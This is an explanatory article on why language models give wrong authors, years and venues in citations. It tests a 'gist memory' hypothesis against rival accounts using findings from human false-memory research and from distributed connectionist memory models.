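# Gist memory and blended facts: can a language model's wrong authors, years and venues be predicted?

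## Blended facts and the gist hypothesis

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods fluently and without any sign of doubt. Researchers call these hallucinations. Some combine real details incorrectly, such as crediting a real author with somebody else's paper or giving a real journal the wrong year. For example, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3, when asked who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", wrongly answered Kaplan.

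The paper is real, but Kaplan had no part in it. Yi Tay is the first of its ten authors. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten different designs to see whether all the designs improve with size in the same way. Kaplan is the lead author of a much better-known 2020 paper, which found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, which explains the shared words in the question.

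### Blends, substitutions, inventions and omissions

A blend is a false statement that joins details from two or more real items. For example, "Kaplan wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*" combines the title of one paper with the author of another. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) used the name "amalgamated hallucinations" for false statements made by combining true ones.

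The wrong value in the blend, the name Kaplan, is a substitution because it comes from another real item. A substitution can also happen without a blend. If the model had replied with the correct title, authors and year of Kaplan's own paper, it would have swapped in a whole record. An invention is a wrong value that nobody can trace to any real item. An omission leaves something out, as when a model names Tay but not the nine co-authors, or says it does not know.

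In practice, it is hard to tell an invention from a substitution. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Each date it gave is somebody's birthday, so each trivially has a source, but nothing links that source to the question. Surnames raise the same problem. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics, and one small model, Qwen3 8B, produced an author called "Smith" in every topic. They interpret this as the model filling in a common surname, not referring to a particular researcher.

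Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested how much a model's wrong answers depend on the subject of the question. They put 12,293 factual queries to LLaMA-3-8B, then blocked the flow of information from the subject (say, "Barack Obama") to the point where the model produces its answer. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise. Their example of an associated error is placing Obama's birth in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. They counted 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so only 16% of the errors depended heavily on what the model had learned about the subject. The cut-off was strict, but the split is still a reason not to treat every error as a mix-up with something specific.

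### How a model comes to hold a fact

A model acquires most of its facts in pretraining, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A second stage, post-training, shapes the result into an assistant. If the model can name a paper's author, it is because its weights make that name likely after the title. Pretraining doesn't file papers under their authors as a library catalogue does. A model's parametric memory is what it can produce from its weights, without searching or reading a source.

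A fact's training-data neighborhood is the set of other facts in the training text that share its words, names or meaning. For Tay's paper, it would include other work on scaling, other papers by the same people, and passages that cite it. A simple measure of closeness is co-occurrence, the number of documents in which two names or terms appear together. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) count co-occurrence in Wikipedia because most developers do not publish their training data.

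By that measure, Kaplan is very close to the paper in question. The first sentence of the paper's abstract cites "Kaplan et al., 2020", so the wrong name appears a line or two below the title. The answer alone therefore does not show whether the model confused two papers about scaling or produced "Kaplan" simply because that name tends to follow those words.

### The hypothesis

Psychologists have long studied a similar mistake in people. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store an experience as two separate traces, a gist trace of its meaning or general pattern and a verbatim trace of its exact details. Verbatim traces fade faster. Once they are gone, people use gist to "fill in the blanks", as *Simulating denial increases false memory rates for abuse unrelated information* puts it, and more readily accept false details that fit. For example, a researcher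 may remember that a paper was about scaling laws and came from a large laboratory, forget who wrote it, and supply a plausible name.

Applied to language models, the hypothesis is that when a model has stored an exact detail weakly but the general pattern around it strongly, it substitutes a value from a closely related item.

Stated that loosely, the hypothesis could fit almost any result, because a determined reader can find some connection between any two papers. Three things need to be specified before anyone looks at the wrong answer.

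If weak storage is supposed to explain an error, we need a way to test for it that doesn't rely on the error itself. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) describe a usable test in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They asked a model each question in 30 rephrasings that added no hints, and also varied the instructions and the settings that control how the model picks its words. If any version produced the right answer, they counted the knowledge as accessible. On a typical accessible question, a Gemma model answered only 17% of the rephrasings correctly and a Llama model 13%, which is consistent with weak storage. If no version worked and the model never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. In those cases, the detail may be missing from the weights, or the testers may not have found the wording that retrieves it. About ten rephrasings were enough to give stable labels.

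"Strongly stored pattern" should mean that the model reliably gets more general facts right, such as a paper's field. The list of close neighbors has to be fixed in advance, based on shared words or co-occurrence counts.

The hypothesis makes four predictions. Wrong values should be of the right type, with a person replaced by another person and a year by another year. They should come from the neighborhood of the correct fact. Errors should be more frequent where that neighborhood has many similar items, and less frequent the more often the exact fact appears in the training text. The second prediction is the most important. The hypothesis is false if a model's wrong answers about weakly stored details match neighbors no more often than they match equally famous values from elsewhere.

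The gist hypothesis is an analogy that needs testing. Fuzzy-trace theory says that people store gist and verbatim traces in parallel. A language model has one set of weights, so "gist" and "verbatim" can only describe which questions it gets right. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), which ran classic memory experiments on models, lists the trade-off between gist and verbatim memory as something still to examine. It also gives a reason to expect the comparison to hold to some extent. On one influential view, human memory predicts as well as it can which piece of information a person will need next, which is formally close to the pretraining objective.

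### Rival explanations

Three simpler accounts could produce many of the same errors.

| Account | Source of the wrong value | Effect of many similar facts nearby | Effect of repeating the exact fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist hypothesis | A close neighbor of the fact | More errors | Fewer errors |
| Preference for popular names | The best-known values of that type | None | Fewer errors |
| Random guess within a type | Anywhere in the type | None | Fewer errors |
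| Copied error | A false statement in the training text | None, unless the false statements cluster there | Fewer errors, if the true version outnumbers the false one |

All four predict that repetition helps, so the ample evidence that models do worse on rare facts does not favor any of them. The useful evidence is in the two middle columns.

Popularity is the most serious rival explanation to the gist hypothesis. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and varied only how famous the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. When all three wrong options were more famous than the right one, they found a correlation of about −0.86 between choosing a famous option and being correct. Most of that correlation follows from the design, because any wrong answer in that condition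 is also a more famous option than the right one.

Accuracy is the better guide, and it hardly changed in several models. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones, and Gemma-2-9b improved from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous but irrelevant name may be easier to rule out than a less famous one that fits the question, which is roughly what the gist hypothesis would predict. Stronger commercial models did do worse with famous options, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet falling from 65.1% to 58.7%.

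Fame seems to affect which wrong option a model picks. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose from the more famous half of the options 66% of the time in the hard condition. If it had spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would have been about 46%.

Multiple-choice questions give the model candidate answers, though, whereas DeepSeek-V3 produced "Kaplan" without any. Ni and colleagues studied free-form answers about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct answer, and 20% to 40% co-occurred with the subject of the question more often than the correct answer did. A model that does not know a film's director may name a better-known director, or someone often mentioned with the film, such as its producer.

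The 40% to 70% range is weaker evidence that the model prefers popular names than it looks, because a wrong name drawn at random from the same pool as the right ones would be the more popular one about half the time. The results also differ widely across the three subjects. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were typically far more famous than the right ones, with Wikipedia pages in a median of 186 languages, against 75. Its wrong film directors were typically more obscure than the right ones, with a median of 5 languages against 21. A preference for famous names would fit the birthplace results but not the director results.

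Random guessing within a type has the strongest theoretical support. Judging whether a statement is valid is easier than producing a valid one, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on that judging task, less some terms that are usually small. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model cannot judge one it has never seen, so it must sometimes produce false ones. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

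*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from storage limits. If true facts are a very small fraction of all plausible statements, a model with limited memory will tend to accept many of the false ones. Both arguments apply even when a false statement does not closely resemble a true one.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps to separate guessing from substitution. Three attempts at Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, which looks like guessing. If a model gives the same wrong name every time, and that name belongs to a similar item, it looks more like substitution. However, guesses need not be evenly spread. One of the three dates was 1 January, which a guessing model might produce more often than other dates.

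The last rival explanation is that the model repeats someone else's mistake. This surely happens, since large collections of text contain errors. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial data containing only true statements, and the models still combined them into false ones. Nobody outside DeepSeek can rule out copying for the Kaplan answer, since the company has not published its training text.

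### Three levels of forecast

Calling these errors "predictable" can mean several things, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

An error forecast estimates how likely a model is to go wrong. Smith and colleagues built one from 38 models and 8,913 generated references. For 16 of the models, whose sizes are public, they scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance and fitted

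quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.81 on climate change, with some 1.2 million works, and about 0.35 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality. That is a good result, and it contains no information about which author or year the model will get wrong.

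A field forecast predicts which part of a record will be wrong. Smith and colleagues' data show why this is a separate task. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, produced nine references on political science, and eight of them gave the author and title of the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. The prompt had asked for distinct references, which may have led the model to change something. A forecasting method would have to identify the year as the weak field before seeing the output.

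A value forecast predicts the specific wrong answer, which for Tay's paper means writing down "Kaplan" before asking the model. The gist hypothesis requires such forecasts to be right more often than a simple baseline that always guesses the most famous person in the field. The Kaplan case can't show whether the error came from gist or popularity, because Kaplan is both a close neighbor of the paper and probably the best-known name in research on scaling laws. Besides Kaplan's work, the introduction to Tay's paper cites work led by Hernandez, Bahri and Henighan, none of whom is among the paper's ten authors. If DeepSeek-V3 had answered with one of those less famous names, the neighborhood would have explained the error much better than popularity.

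## What experiments on people show about predictable false memories

In some memory experiments, the experimenter can make a value forecast by predicting the exact word that many participants will falsely remember. As early as 1894, the psychologist E. A. Kirkpatrick noticed that students who had heard "spool", "thimble" and "knife" often reported hearing "thread", "needle" and "fork" as well.

### Lists built around a missing word

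James Deese studied the effect systematically in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived his method in 1995. Psychologists now call this method the Deese–Roediger–McDermott paradigm. The experimenter chooses a word, such as "sleep", and looks up the 15 words that people most often think of when they hear it: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream and so on. Participants listen to those 15 words but never hear "sleep". The experimenter warns them not to guess, and they write down every word they remember. After several lists, they usually take a recognition test, in which they mark each word as old or new.

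Participants recall the missing word, called the lure, about as often as words from the middle of the list. On recognition tests, they typically accept it at least as often as words they heard.

Some word lists produce false memories far more often than others. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. More than 60% of participants falsely recalled "window", "sleep", "smell" and "doctor" after hearing the matching lists, but only 20% falsely recalled "fruit" and 10% "king". The experimenters had built all the lists in much the same way, so the method alone does not explain the differences.

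### Two traces with opposite effects

According to fuzzy-trace theory, lures are appealing because people store two traces in parallel, a verbatim trace of the exact words and a gist trace of their meaning. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and Brainerd, 2026) gives the example of someone who reads "pine", "oak" and "willow" and then has to judge "maple". If a verbatim trace comes to mind, the person can reject "maple" because they remember which trees they read, a process called recollection rejection. If they recall only the gist, that the words were names of trees, "maple" seems familiar and they tend to accept it.

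Verbatim traces fade sooner than gist traces, so people gradually lose the memories that would help them reject a lure but keep the ones that lead them to accept it. A very strong gist can make a lure familiar and sometimes also produce a vivid but false memory of the lure being presented, which researchers call phantom recollection.

The theory also predicts that children will sometimes make fewer of these errors than adults, because the ability to connect the meanings of separate words matures slowly. Liu and Brainerd report that many experiments have found this pattern. It would be hard to explain if false memories were only a symptom of poor memory.

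### Measuring the traces separately

A person who accepts "maple" may be relying on gist, having a phantom recollection or guessing. The conjoint-recognition model separates these possibilities using data from three groups given different instructions. One group is told to accept only studied words (V, for verbatim), another only new words that resemble studied ones (G, for gist), and the third both (VG). Each group judges studied words, lures and unrelated new words, which produces nine acceptance rates that the model explains with nine probabilities.

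| Symbol | The probability that… |
|---|---|
| I | a studied word brings back the verbatim trace of its own presentation |
| E | failing that, it brings back the trace of a related studied word, so that the person mistakes it for a new one |
| S_t | failing both, the studied word seems familiar because of its gist |
| R | a lure brings back the verbatim trace of a related studied word (recollection rejection) |
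| P | failing that, the lure produces a phantom recollection |
| S_r | failing both, the lure seems familiar because of its gist |
| b_V, b_G, b_VG | with no memory to go on, the person accepts the word anyway, under each instruction |

The acceptance rates follow from these probabilities.

| Instruction | Studied word | Lure | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | I + (1−I)(1−E)[S_t + (1−S_t)b_V] | (1−R)P + (1−R)(1−P)[S_r + (1−S_r)b_V] | b_V |
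| G | (1−I)E + (1−I)(1−E)[S_t + (1−S_t)b_G] | R + (1−R)(1−P)[S_r + (1−S_r)b_G] | b_G |
| VG | I + (1−I)E + (1−I)(1−E)[S_t + (1−S_t)b_VG] | R + (1−R)P + (1−R)(1−P)[S_r + (1−S_r)b_VG] | b_VG |

Researchers cannot test a model with nine free parameters using only nine rates, so they usually assume that b_G equals b_VG. The interpretation of E has also changed. *Representation of shared surface information and false memory* cites a recent meta-analysis that links E to memory for context, not to the trace of another word.

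To see how the model works, take a lure with the invented values R = 0.30, P = 0.10 and S_r = 0.40, and set all three guessing rates to 0.10. Under instruction V, where accepting the lure is a mistake, the acceptance rate is

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.07 + 0.29 = 0.36.

Now suppose a week passes and R falls to 0.05 while everything else stays the same. The rate rises to 0.49 because the person has lost most of the verbatim traces that allowed them to say no, even though they have gained no new false information.

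Before the delay, the model's acceptance rates for the lure are 0.36 under V, 0.59 under G and 0.66 under VG. The V and G rates should add up to the VG rate, because a word is either studied or new, but they add up to 0.95. The extra 0.29 arises because familiarity and guessing lead people to accept the lure whatever the question is.

Two experimental results that Liu and Brainerd review match predictions of the gist hypothesis for language models. Both come from a simplified version of the test, in which people label each word as old, similar or novel. Repeating the studied words raised the verbatim estimate for those words but did not change the gist estimates. Adding more members of a category to the list raised both gist estimates. For a language model, the equivalents would be repeating a fact in the training text and adding similar facts nearby.

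Recollection rejection looks weak in the simplified test. Liu and Brainerd analyzed two studies in depth because both had found it reliably, but its estimated probability was only 0.03 to 0.09. In one of these studies, the estimate varied with the gist estimates more often than with the other verbatim estimates. Recollection rejection is substantially more common in the original test, and Liu and Brainerd suspect that the simplified format makes it especially difficult.

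### Wrong names for faces and places

Word lists test memory for something that happened minutes earlier, whereas a question about a paper's author tests general knowledge. Bialer and Brainerd (2025) came closer to testing general knowledge in *Deep distortions in faces and places*. They showed 118 students pictures of 100 famous people, each with a statement to mark true or false within ten seconds. The statement with a portrait of Alexander Hamilton might name him, James Madison or John Adams. Other students saw two names joined by "or".

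Students accepted the right name 61% of the time and the two wrong names 37% and 40% of the time. These rates add up to 138%, although only one name is right for each face. No student judged the same face twice, so the result shows inconsistency across the group but does not prove that any one student held contradictory beliefs.

Gist explains only a small part of these acceptance rates. Bialer and Brainerd also showed students ten computer-generated faces with invented names, and the students accepted those names about 30% of the time. For the famous faces, the researchers fitted a version of the conjoint-recognition model and estimated a guessing rate of 0.33 and gist probabilities of only 0.08 and 0.12 for the wrong names. For Madison's slot, that gives 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.33 = 0.38, close to the observed 37%. Gist therefore adds about five percentage points for one wrong name and eight for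 the other, and a general readiness to answer "true" accounts for the rest. For photographs of places around the students' own campus, the same calculation gives a larger effect, roughly 10 to 16 points.

The estimate for verbatim memory was zero in both experiments. It was zero even for students who had spent at least seven semesters on the campus, although they identified the buildings better than newer students did. In this model, verbatim retrieval means recalling an occasion on which one learned the name, so knowing a library's name after years of walking past it counts as gist. A language model's stored facts call for a broader definition of "verbatim", one that covers any way the language model produces the exact name.

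Another difficulty is that one item can have several gists. Bialer and Brainerd mention a photograph of Lisa Kudrow paired with the name of Courteney Cox, her co-star in the TV series *Friends*. Someone who remembers only "an actress from *Friends*" may accept the name, but someone who remembers "a blonde actress" will not, because Cox is dark-haired. Either outcome fits the theory unless the researcher specifies the relevant gist beforehand.

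### Which lists produce the lure

In 2001 Roediger, Watson, McDermott and Gallo looked for properties that explain why some word lists produce much more false recall than others. Across their 55 lists of 15 words, false recall ranged from 1% to 65%. Their main candidate was backward associative strength, the average probability that a word on the list makes people think of the lure. Researchers measure it by giving people a word such as "bed" and counting how many reply "sleep". The average is 0.431 for the "sleep" list and 0.045 for the "butterfly" list.

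They compared it with six other properties: the lure's length, how common it is in print, how concrete it is, how strongly it evokes the list words, how many links the list words have with one another, and how many of the list words people correctly recalled.

Backward associative strength had a correlation of 0.73 with false recall across the lists, which by itself accounts for about 53% of the variation. All seven properties together accounted for 68%. The only other property that made a clear separate contribution was how many of the real words people remembered. When they remembered more of them, they falsely recalled the lure less often (a correlation of −0.43). People also falsely recalled longer lures less often, but that relationship disappeared once the analysis included the other properties.

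Some of the unexplained variation is noise, since no list produces exactly the same rate in two groups of people. When the researchers split their data in half, the two sets of false-recall rates correlated at 0.90. They squared that figure to get a ceiling of 81% on the variation that could be explained, and concluded that they had explained 84% of that. By the usual convention, the ceiling is the reliability without squaring, which is at least 90%, and this lowers the share to about three-quarters.

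The 68% also overstates how well the regression could forecast false memories. The researchers fitted the regression to the same 55 lists that they used to judge it, and adjusting for the seven predictors lowers the figure to about 63%. One of the two predictors that mattered, the number of real words people recall, is known only after the test. The other, backward associative strength, is available beforehand, so the 53% is the better guide to what an experimenter could have predicted.

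Even so, the association measure predicts false recall better than popularity does. How common the lure is in print was not significantly related to false recall, with a correlation of only 0.17 in size, and Deese had found no relationship either. All the lures were ordinary words, so this is a weaker test than comparing world-famous researchers with obscure ones, but it shows that a strong association can produce a predictable error even without fame.

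The direction of the association also appears to matter. How strongly the lure evokes the list words had almost no relationship with false recall, partly because the experimenters had chosen the list words for that property, which left little variation to study. Still, co-occurrence is the same in both directions, so it cannot be used to tell whether a title makes people think of Kaplan or Kaplan makes people think of the title.

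Some lists don't fit the pattern. The words queen, crown, palace and throne evoke "king" quite strongly, but the list containing them produced the least false recall of the 36 that Stadler and colleagues tested. In another study, experimenters built 19 new lists with weak associations to their lures. Many produced very few errors, as expected, but the lists for "wish" and "justice" still produced fairly high error rates.

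### Association without gist

Roediger and his colleagues explain these results without a separate gist trace. In their activation-monitoring account, hearing "bed" and "rest" activates the idea of sleep, whether or not the listener notices. Later the listener has to decide whether they heard "sleep" or only thought of it.

Psychologists call that decision source monitoring. According to Marcia Johnson and her colleagues, people make it by checking what kind of detail a memory contains. Memories of real events tend to include sights and sounds, while memories of one's own thoughts include more of the thinking. A lure that came strongly to mind during the list can acquire some of the same details as the real words. In some experiments, people even attributed a word to one of two speakers when neither had said it.

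Pierce, Gallo and colleagues (2005), in *The modality effect in false recognition*, describe two opportunities to catch the error. While listening, a person may think of "sleep" and notice that nobody has said it. At the test, they may accept a word only if they have a distinctive memory of it, which makes lures easier to reject. Other findings fit this account. People falsely recall fewer words when they read the lists than when they hear them, at least when the test is also written. People with Alzheimer's disease have largely normal activation but poorer monitoring. They recall fewer real words than healthy people do but produce the lure at least as often. Warning people about the illusion before they hear the lists reduces it but does not remove it.

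Fuzzy-trace theory can accommodate much of this evidence. For example, better verbatim traces should help people both recall more real words and reject more lures. The more serious disagreement is about whether researchers can measure gist in advance. The lists for "sweet" and "bitter" share the words sour, taste and chocolate, but people falsely recalled "sweet" 54% of the time and "bitter" 1% of the time. Roediger and his colleagues objected that fuzzy-trace theory provided no independent way to determine which list has more gist. Inferring it from the false memories would be circular. Defining it as backward associative strength would work, but the prediction would then be the same as theirs.

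Conjoint recognition does not remove this objection, because it estimates gist from the same acceptance rates that a forecast would have to predict. A list of neighbors based on shared words or co-occurrence avoids the circularity, but if it predicted a language model's errors, the result would support an explanation based on association at least as much as one based on gist.

### Joining parts of two memories

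In the word-list experiments, the false memory is a whole word. A blend of two papers is more like an error that Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran describe in *Memory-conjunction errors* (1992). After meeting a Mr. Gillcrest and a Mr. Rosemond, a man addresses one of them as "Mr. Rosecrest". The researchers suggest that a psychology student who has been reading about Elizabeth Loftus and John Morton might pick "Lofton" on a multiple-choice test.

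In their first experiment, 48 students spent about 20 minutes memorizing 24 two-syllable nonsense words. After a 15-minute distraction, they saw a list of 18 words and circled the ones they had studied. Some of the unstudied words combined syllables from two studied words, while others combined one studied syllable with a new one. Students circled 93% of the studied words and 33% of the recombined ones, slightly more than three times the rate for words with a new syllable. Another group was explicitly warned about recombined words but still circled 19% of them, again about three times the rate for words with a new syllable.

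The effect also appeared when people had to produce the answer themselves. Twenty-four students learned 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear" and later wrote down as many as they could. Each student correctly recalled about nine. Across the whole group, they paired nouns from two different sentences about 19 times, which would be called substitution in a language model, and introduced a noun from outside the list only three times, which would be called invention.

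Faces gave similar results. The experimenters made line drawings of faces whose eyes and nose could be swapped. In the experiment with the fullest set of comparisons, students accepted 71% of the faces they had studied, 52% of those that combined two studied faces, 19% of those with only one studied half and 13% of entirely new faces. The difference between 19% and 13% was not statistically significant, and errors were common only when both halves came from studied faces.

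Reinitz and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Separate judges rated the recombined faces no more similar to the studied ones than faces with a single studied half were. In another experiment, every studied feature appeared equally often in both kinds of false face, and the difference persisted. The students in that experiment were also sure of themselves, rating their confidence in recombined faces at 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for faces they had seen.

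*Study repetition and the rejection of conjunction lures* reports that participants made more conjunction errors when they had to answer quickly. The explanation resembles recollection rejection. People are inclined to say yes quickly because the parts are familiar, but with more time they can remember the original combination and answer no.

These experiments create a problem for the gist hypothesis. Reinitz and colleagues paired the syllables and the nouns at random, and the nonsense words had no meaning, so shared meaning cannot explain why people joined them. It was enough that people had learned the items in the same session. A language model could also mix two facts because they appear in the same document or have the same format, even if their subjects have little in common. A study that looked for neighbors only by meaning would mistake some of those errors for inventions.

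### Years and other quantities

Names can only be exchanged, but years and quantities can also be averaged. Reinitz and colleagues use this distinction when they separate recollections that combine parts of several memories from those that are a compromise between them.

The best-known theory of such compromises is the category adjustment model, which Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea proposed in 2000. It starts from a familiar pattern: when people reproduce lines of different lengths from memory, they tend to make the long ones too short and the short ones too long. According to the model, people combine an uncertain memory with what they know about the category:

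estimate = w × remembered value + (1 − w) × category average.

The weight w is larger when the memory is more precise. If both sources of uncertainty follow a bell curve, the most accurate choice is

w = category variance ÷ (category variance + memory variance).

Suppose someone remembers a paper as being from 2016, and papers on its topic date from 2020 on average, with a standard deviation of two years. If the memory has a standard deviation of one year, w is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 and the estimate is about 2017. If the memory has a standard deviation of four years, w falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2 and the estimate moves to about 2019. The adjustment introduces a bias but makes the answers more accurate on average, because it reduces large random errors.

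Category boundaries also have an effect. *Estimating stimuli from contrasting categories* (2007) describes four experiments in which people estimated the sizes of squares from two neighboring or overlapping sets. In the model it tests, people use the limits of a set to rule out extreme answers. Similarly, someone who knows that a paper responds to a 2017 discovery will not date it to 2015, however vague their memory.

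The evidence for a pull toward the average is weaker than the model's influence suggests. Huttenlocher and colleagues tested it with the fatness of drawn fish, the grayness of squares and the length of lines, but they analyzed averages over many trials. In a session of short lines, the average of all the lines and the last few lines are both short, so averaged data cannot show which of them influences people.

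Duffy and Smith (2017), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, repeated the line experiment with 41 people, each of whom reproduced 192 lines, and analyzed every response separately. They found a bias toward recently seen lines rather than toward the running average, and no sign that participants gradually learned the range of lengths and used it. Their result shows that an apparent drift toward the center can come from a few specific items. It does not refute the whole theory, because they repeated only one of the three original experiments, on different screens and with slightly different lines.

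The same ambiguity could arise with wrong years in references. A language model might produce the typical year for a topic or copy the year of a particular similar paper. Telling these apart requires comparing each wrong year with the years of individual similar papers and with their average, not just checking whether errors move toward the middle. Neither Huttenlocher's group nor Duffy and Smith tested people on dates, so applying the memory model to years is an extrapolation.

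### Planted details

People also misremember because others have misinformed them. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues, participants saw slides of a car at a stop sign and then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign. Many later remembered seeing a yield sign.

Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, accepts fuzzy-trace theory's account of word lists but argues that the theory adds little to the understanding of planted memories. A person who wrongly accepts "sleep" as a word from the list has an accurate but imprecise memory that the words were about sleeping, which Schooler calls fuzzy rather than false. A person who remembers a planted yield sign has acquired a new and inaccurate memory. The true sign and the planted one have much the same gist, so gist gives no reason to prefer either.

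The theory's explanation is that the suggestion creates its own verbatim trace and makes the original harder to retrieve. It correctly predicts that people will accept more planted details and fewer true ones. Schooler replies that any theory in which both memories survive makes the same prediction. He also finds that the theory doesn't make clear how susceptibility should change with age. He prefers to separate accepting a suggestion at the time from remembering it later. Children may accept suggestions more readily but also forget them sooner, which could explain why studies disagree about whether children are more suggestible than adults.

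*Fuzzy-Trace Theory and False Memory* presents the distinction between the two traces as an explanation for very different kinds of false memory, in the laboratory and in everyday life. That breadth does not answer Schooler's objection that the distinction does not help explain this case. For language models, the closest equivalent of a planted detail is an error copied from the training text. Someone who has that text may be able to predict the error perfectly, but the error is not evidence of gist memory.

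### From error rates to particular errors

The human findings differ in how much they specify before anyone takes the test.

| Finding | What it can predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conjoint recognition | How acceptance of a given lure changes with forgetting, repetition or a stronger gist | Which false item will come to mind |
| Word lists | A specific false word and, less precisely, how often people will recall it | Which individuals will recall it |
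| Conjunction errors | That wrong parts will mostly come from other studied items | Which item will supply the part |
| Category adjustment | The direction of an error in a quantity, and its approximate size | Whether the wrong value comes from a specific neighbor |
| Planted details | The exact wrong detail | How many people will accept it |

Only the word lists let experimenters predict a specific error that nobody has stated to the participants. Even there, the experimenters have an advantage because they begin with the lure and build the list around it. Anyone forecasting a language model's mistake has to start with the facts in the training text and work out which wrong answer those facts make likely.

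Deese's early work gives some reason to think that specific false memories can be predicted. When the words on a list were strongly linked to one another, people added fewer false words overall, but those who did add one were more likely to choose the same word. A tightly connected set of facts might therefore produce errors that are rare but easy to name in advance. To forecast the wrong author of *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, one would measure how strongly the words of the title lead to each researcher's name in the training text, and check whether the link to Kaplan is the strongest.

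## Why facts stored in shared weights can mix

In a language model, the strength of the link between a paper's title and an author's name depends on weights that also carry the links for every other paper, so training on one fact can change the model's answers about others. Psychologists worked out many of the consequences of sharing weights this way decades before chatbots existed.

### Memories as changes to connections

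*Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) described a memory made of many simple units that excite or inhibit one another through adjustable connections. McClelland developed the idea through the 1990s. His *Memory as a Constructive Process* describes the trace of an experience as a pattern of adjustments to the connections, with no storage place of its own.

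Similar things activate overlapping groups of units. A cheetah and a leopard share more units with each other than with a flamingo, so an experience with cheetahs also adjusts connections that the network uses for leopards. Remembering therefore means constructing something from the traces of many experiences. McClelland compares this to how an archaeologist rebuilds a dinosaur from bones found near each other, some of which may belong to a different dinosaur.

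McClelland (1994), in *The Organization of Memory*, extends the account to facts such as "an oak is a tree" and describes a network by David Rumelhart that shows why overlap is useful. Rumelhart gave the network a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and trained it to activate every correct completion. He went through the whole set of statements about plants and animals many times and corrected the connections slightly after each one. The network developed similar internal patterns for similar things.

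He then trained the network on only three facts about sparrows, that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. When he tested it on other statements, its outputs correctly indicated that a sparrow can fly, has wings and is small. They gave no clear answer on the sparrow's color or whether it can sing.

In gist hypothesis terms, the network had the gist of a sparrow without the details. Rumelhart's network didn't have to choose a color for the sparrow. If he had required one, it would most likely have chosen the color of the robin or the canary, the birds with the most similar patterns. A language model that has begun a sentence with "The author is" faces a similar forced choice.

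### How one fact can override another

The simplest network that stores facts in this way fits into one equation. Write each title as a list of numbers k, scaled to length 1, and each author as a list v. Storing a fact means adding the product of its two lists to the weights. If fact i appears nᵢ times in training, asking for the author of title j returns

answer = nⱼvⱼ + Σ nᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other facts. The term kᵢ·kⱼ measures how much two titles overlap, and it is 0 for titles with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. The first part of the answer is the correct author, and everything in the sum is interference.

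In an invented example, Tay's paper appears 5 times in training and Kaplan's appears 20 times, and their titles overlap by 0.6. Asking about Tay's paper returns Tay with a strength of 5 and Kaplan with a strength of 20 × 0.6 = 12. A more famous paper on an unrelated subject, with 100 appearances and an overlap of 0.02, contributes only 2. The network therefore wrongly answers Kaplan, whose paper has the largest product of frequency and similarity among the other papers. In such a network, multiplying frequency by similarity would predict wrong answers better than using either alone.

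Language models learn by error correction, which resists interference much better. Training changes each weight only as far as doing so reduces the current error. Suppose the simple network has already learned Kaplan's paper perfectly, so that Tay's title returns Kaplan with strength 0.6 and Tay with strength 0. If each exposure to Tay's paper closes 30% of the gap between the network's answer and the right one, the strengths after one exposure are 0.42 for Kaplan and 0.30 for Tay. After two exposures they are 0.29 and 0.51, so the network answers correctly.

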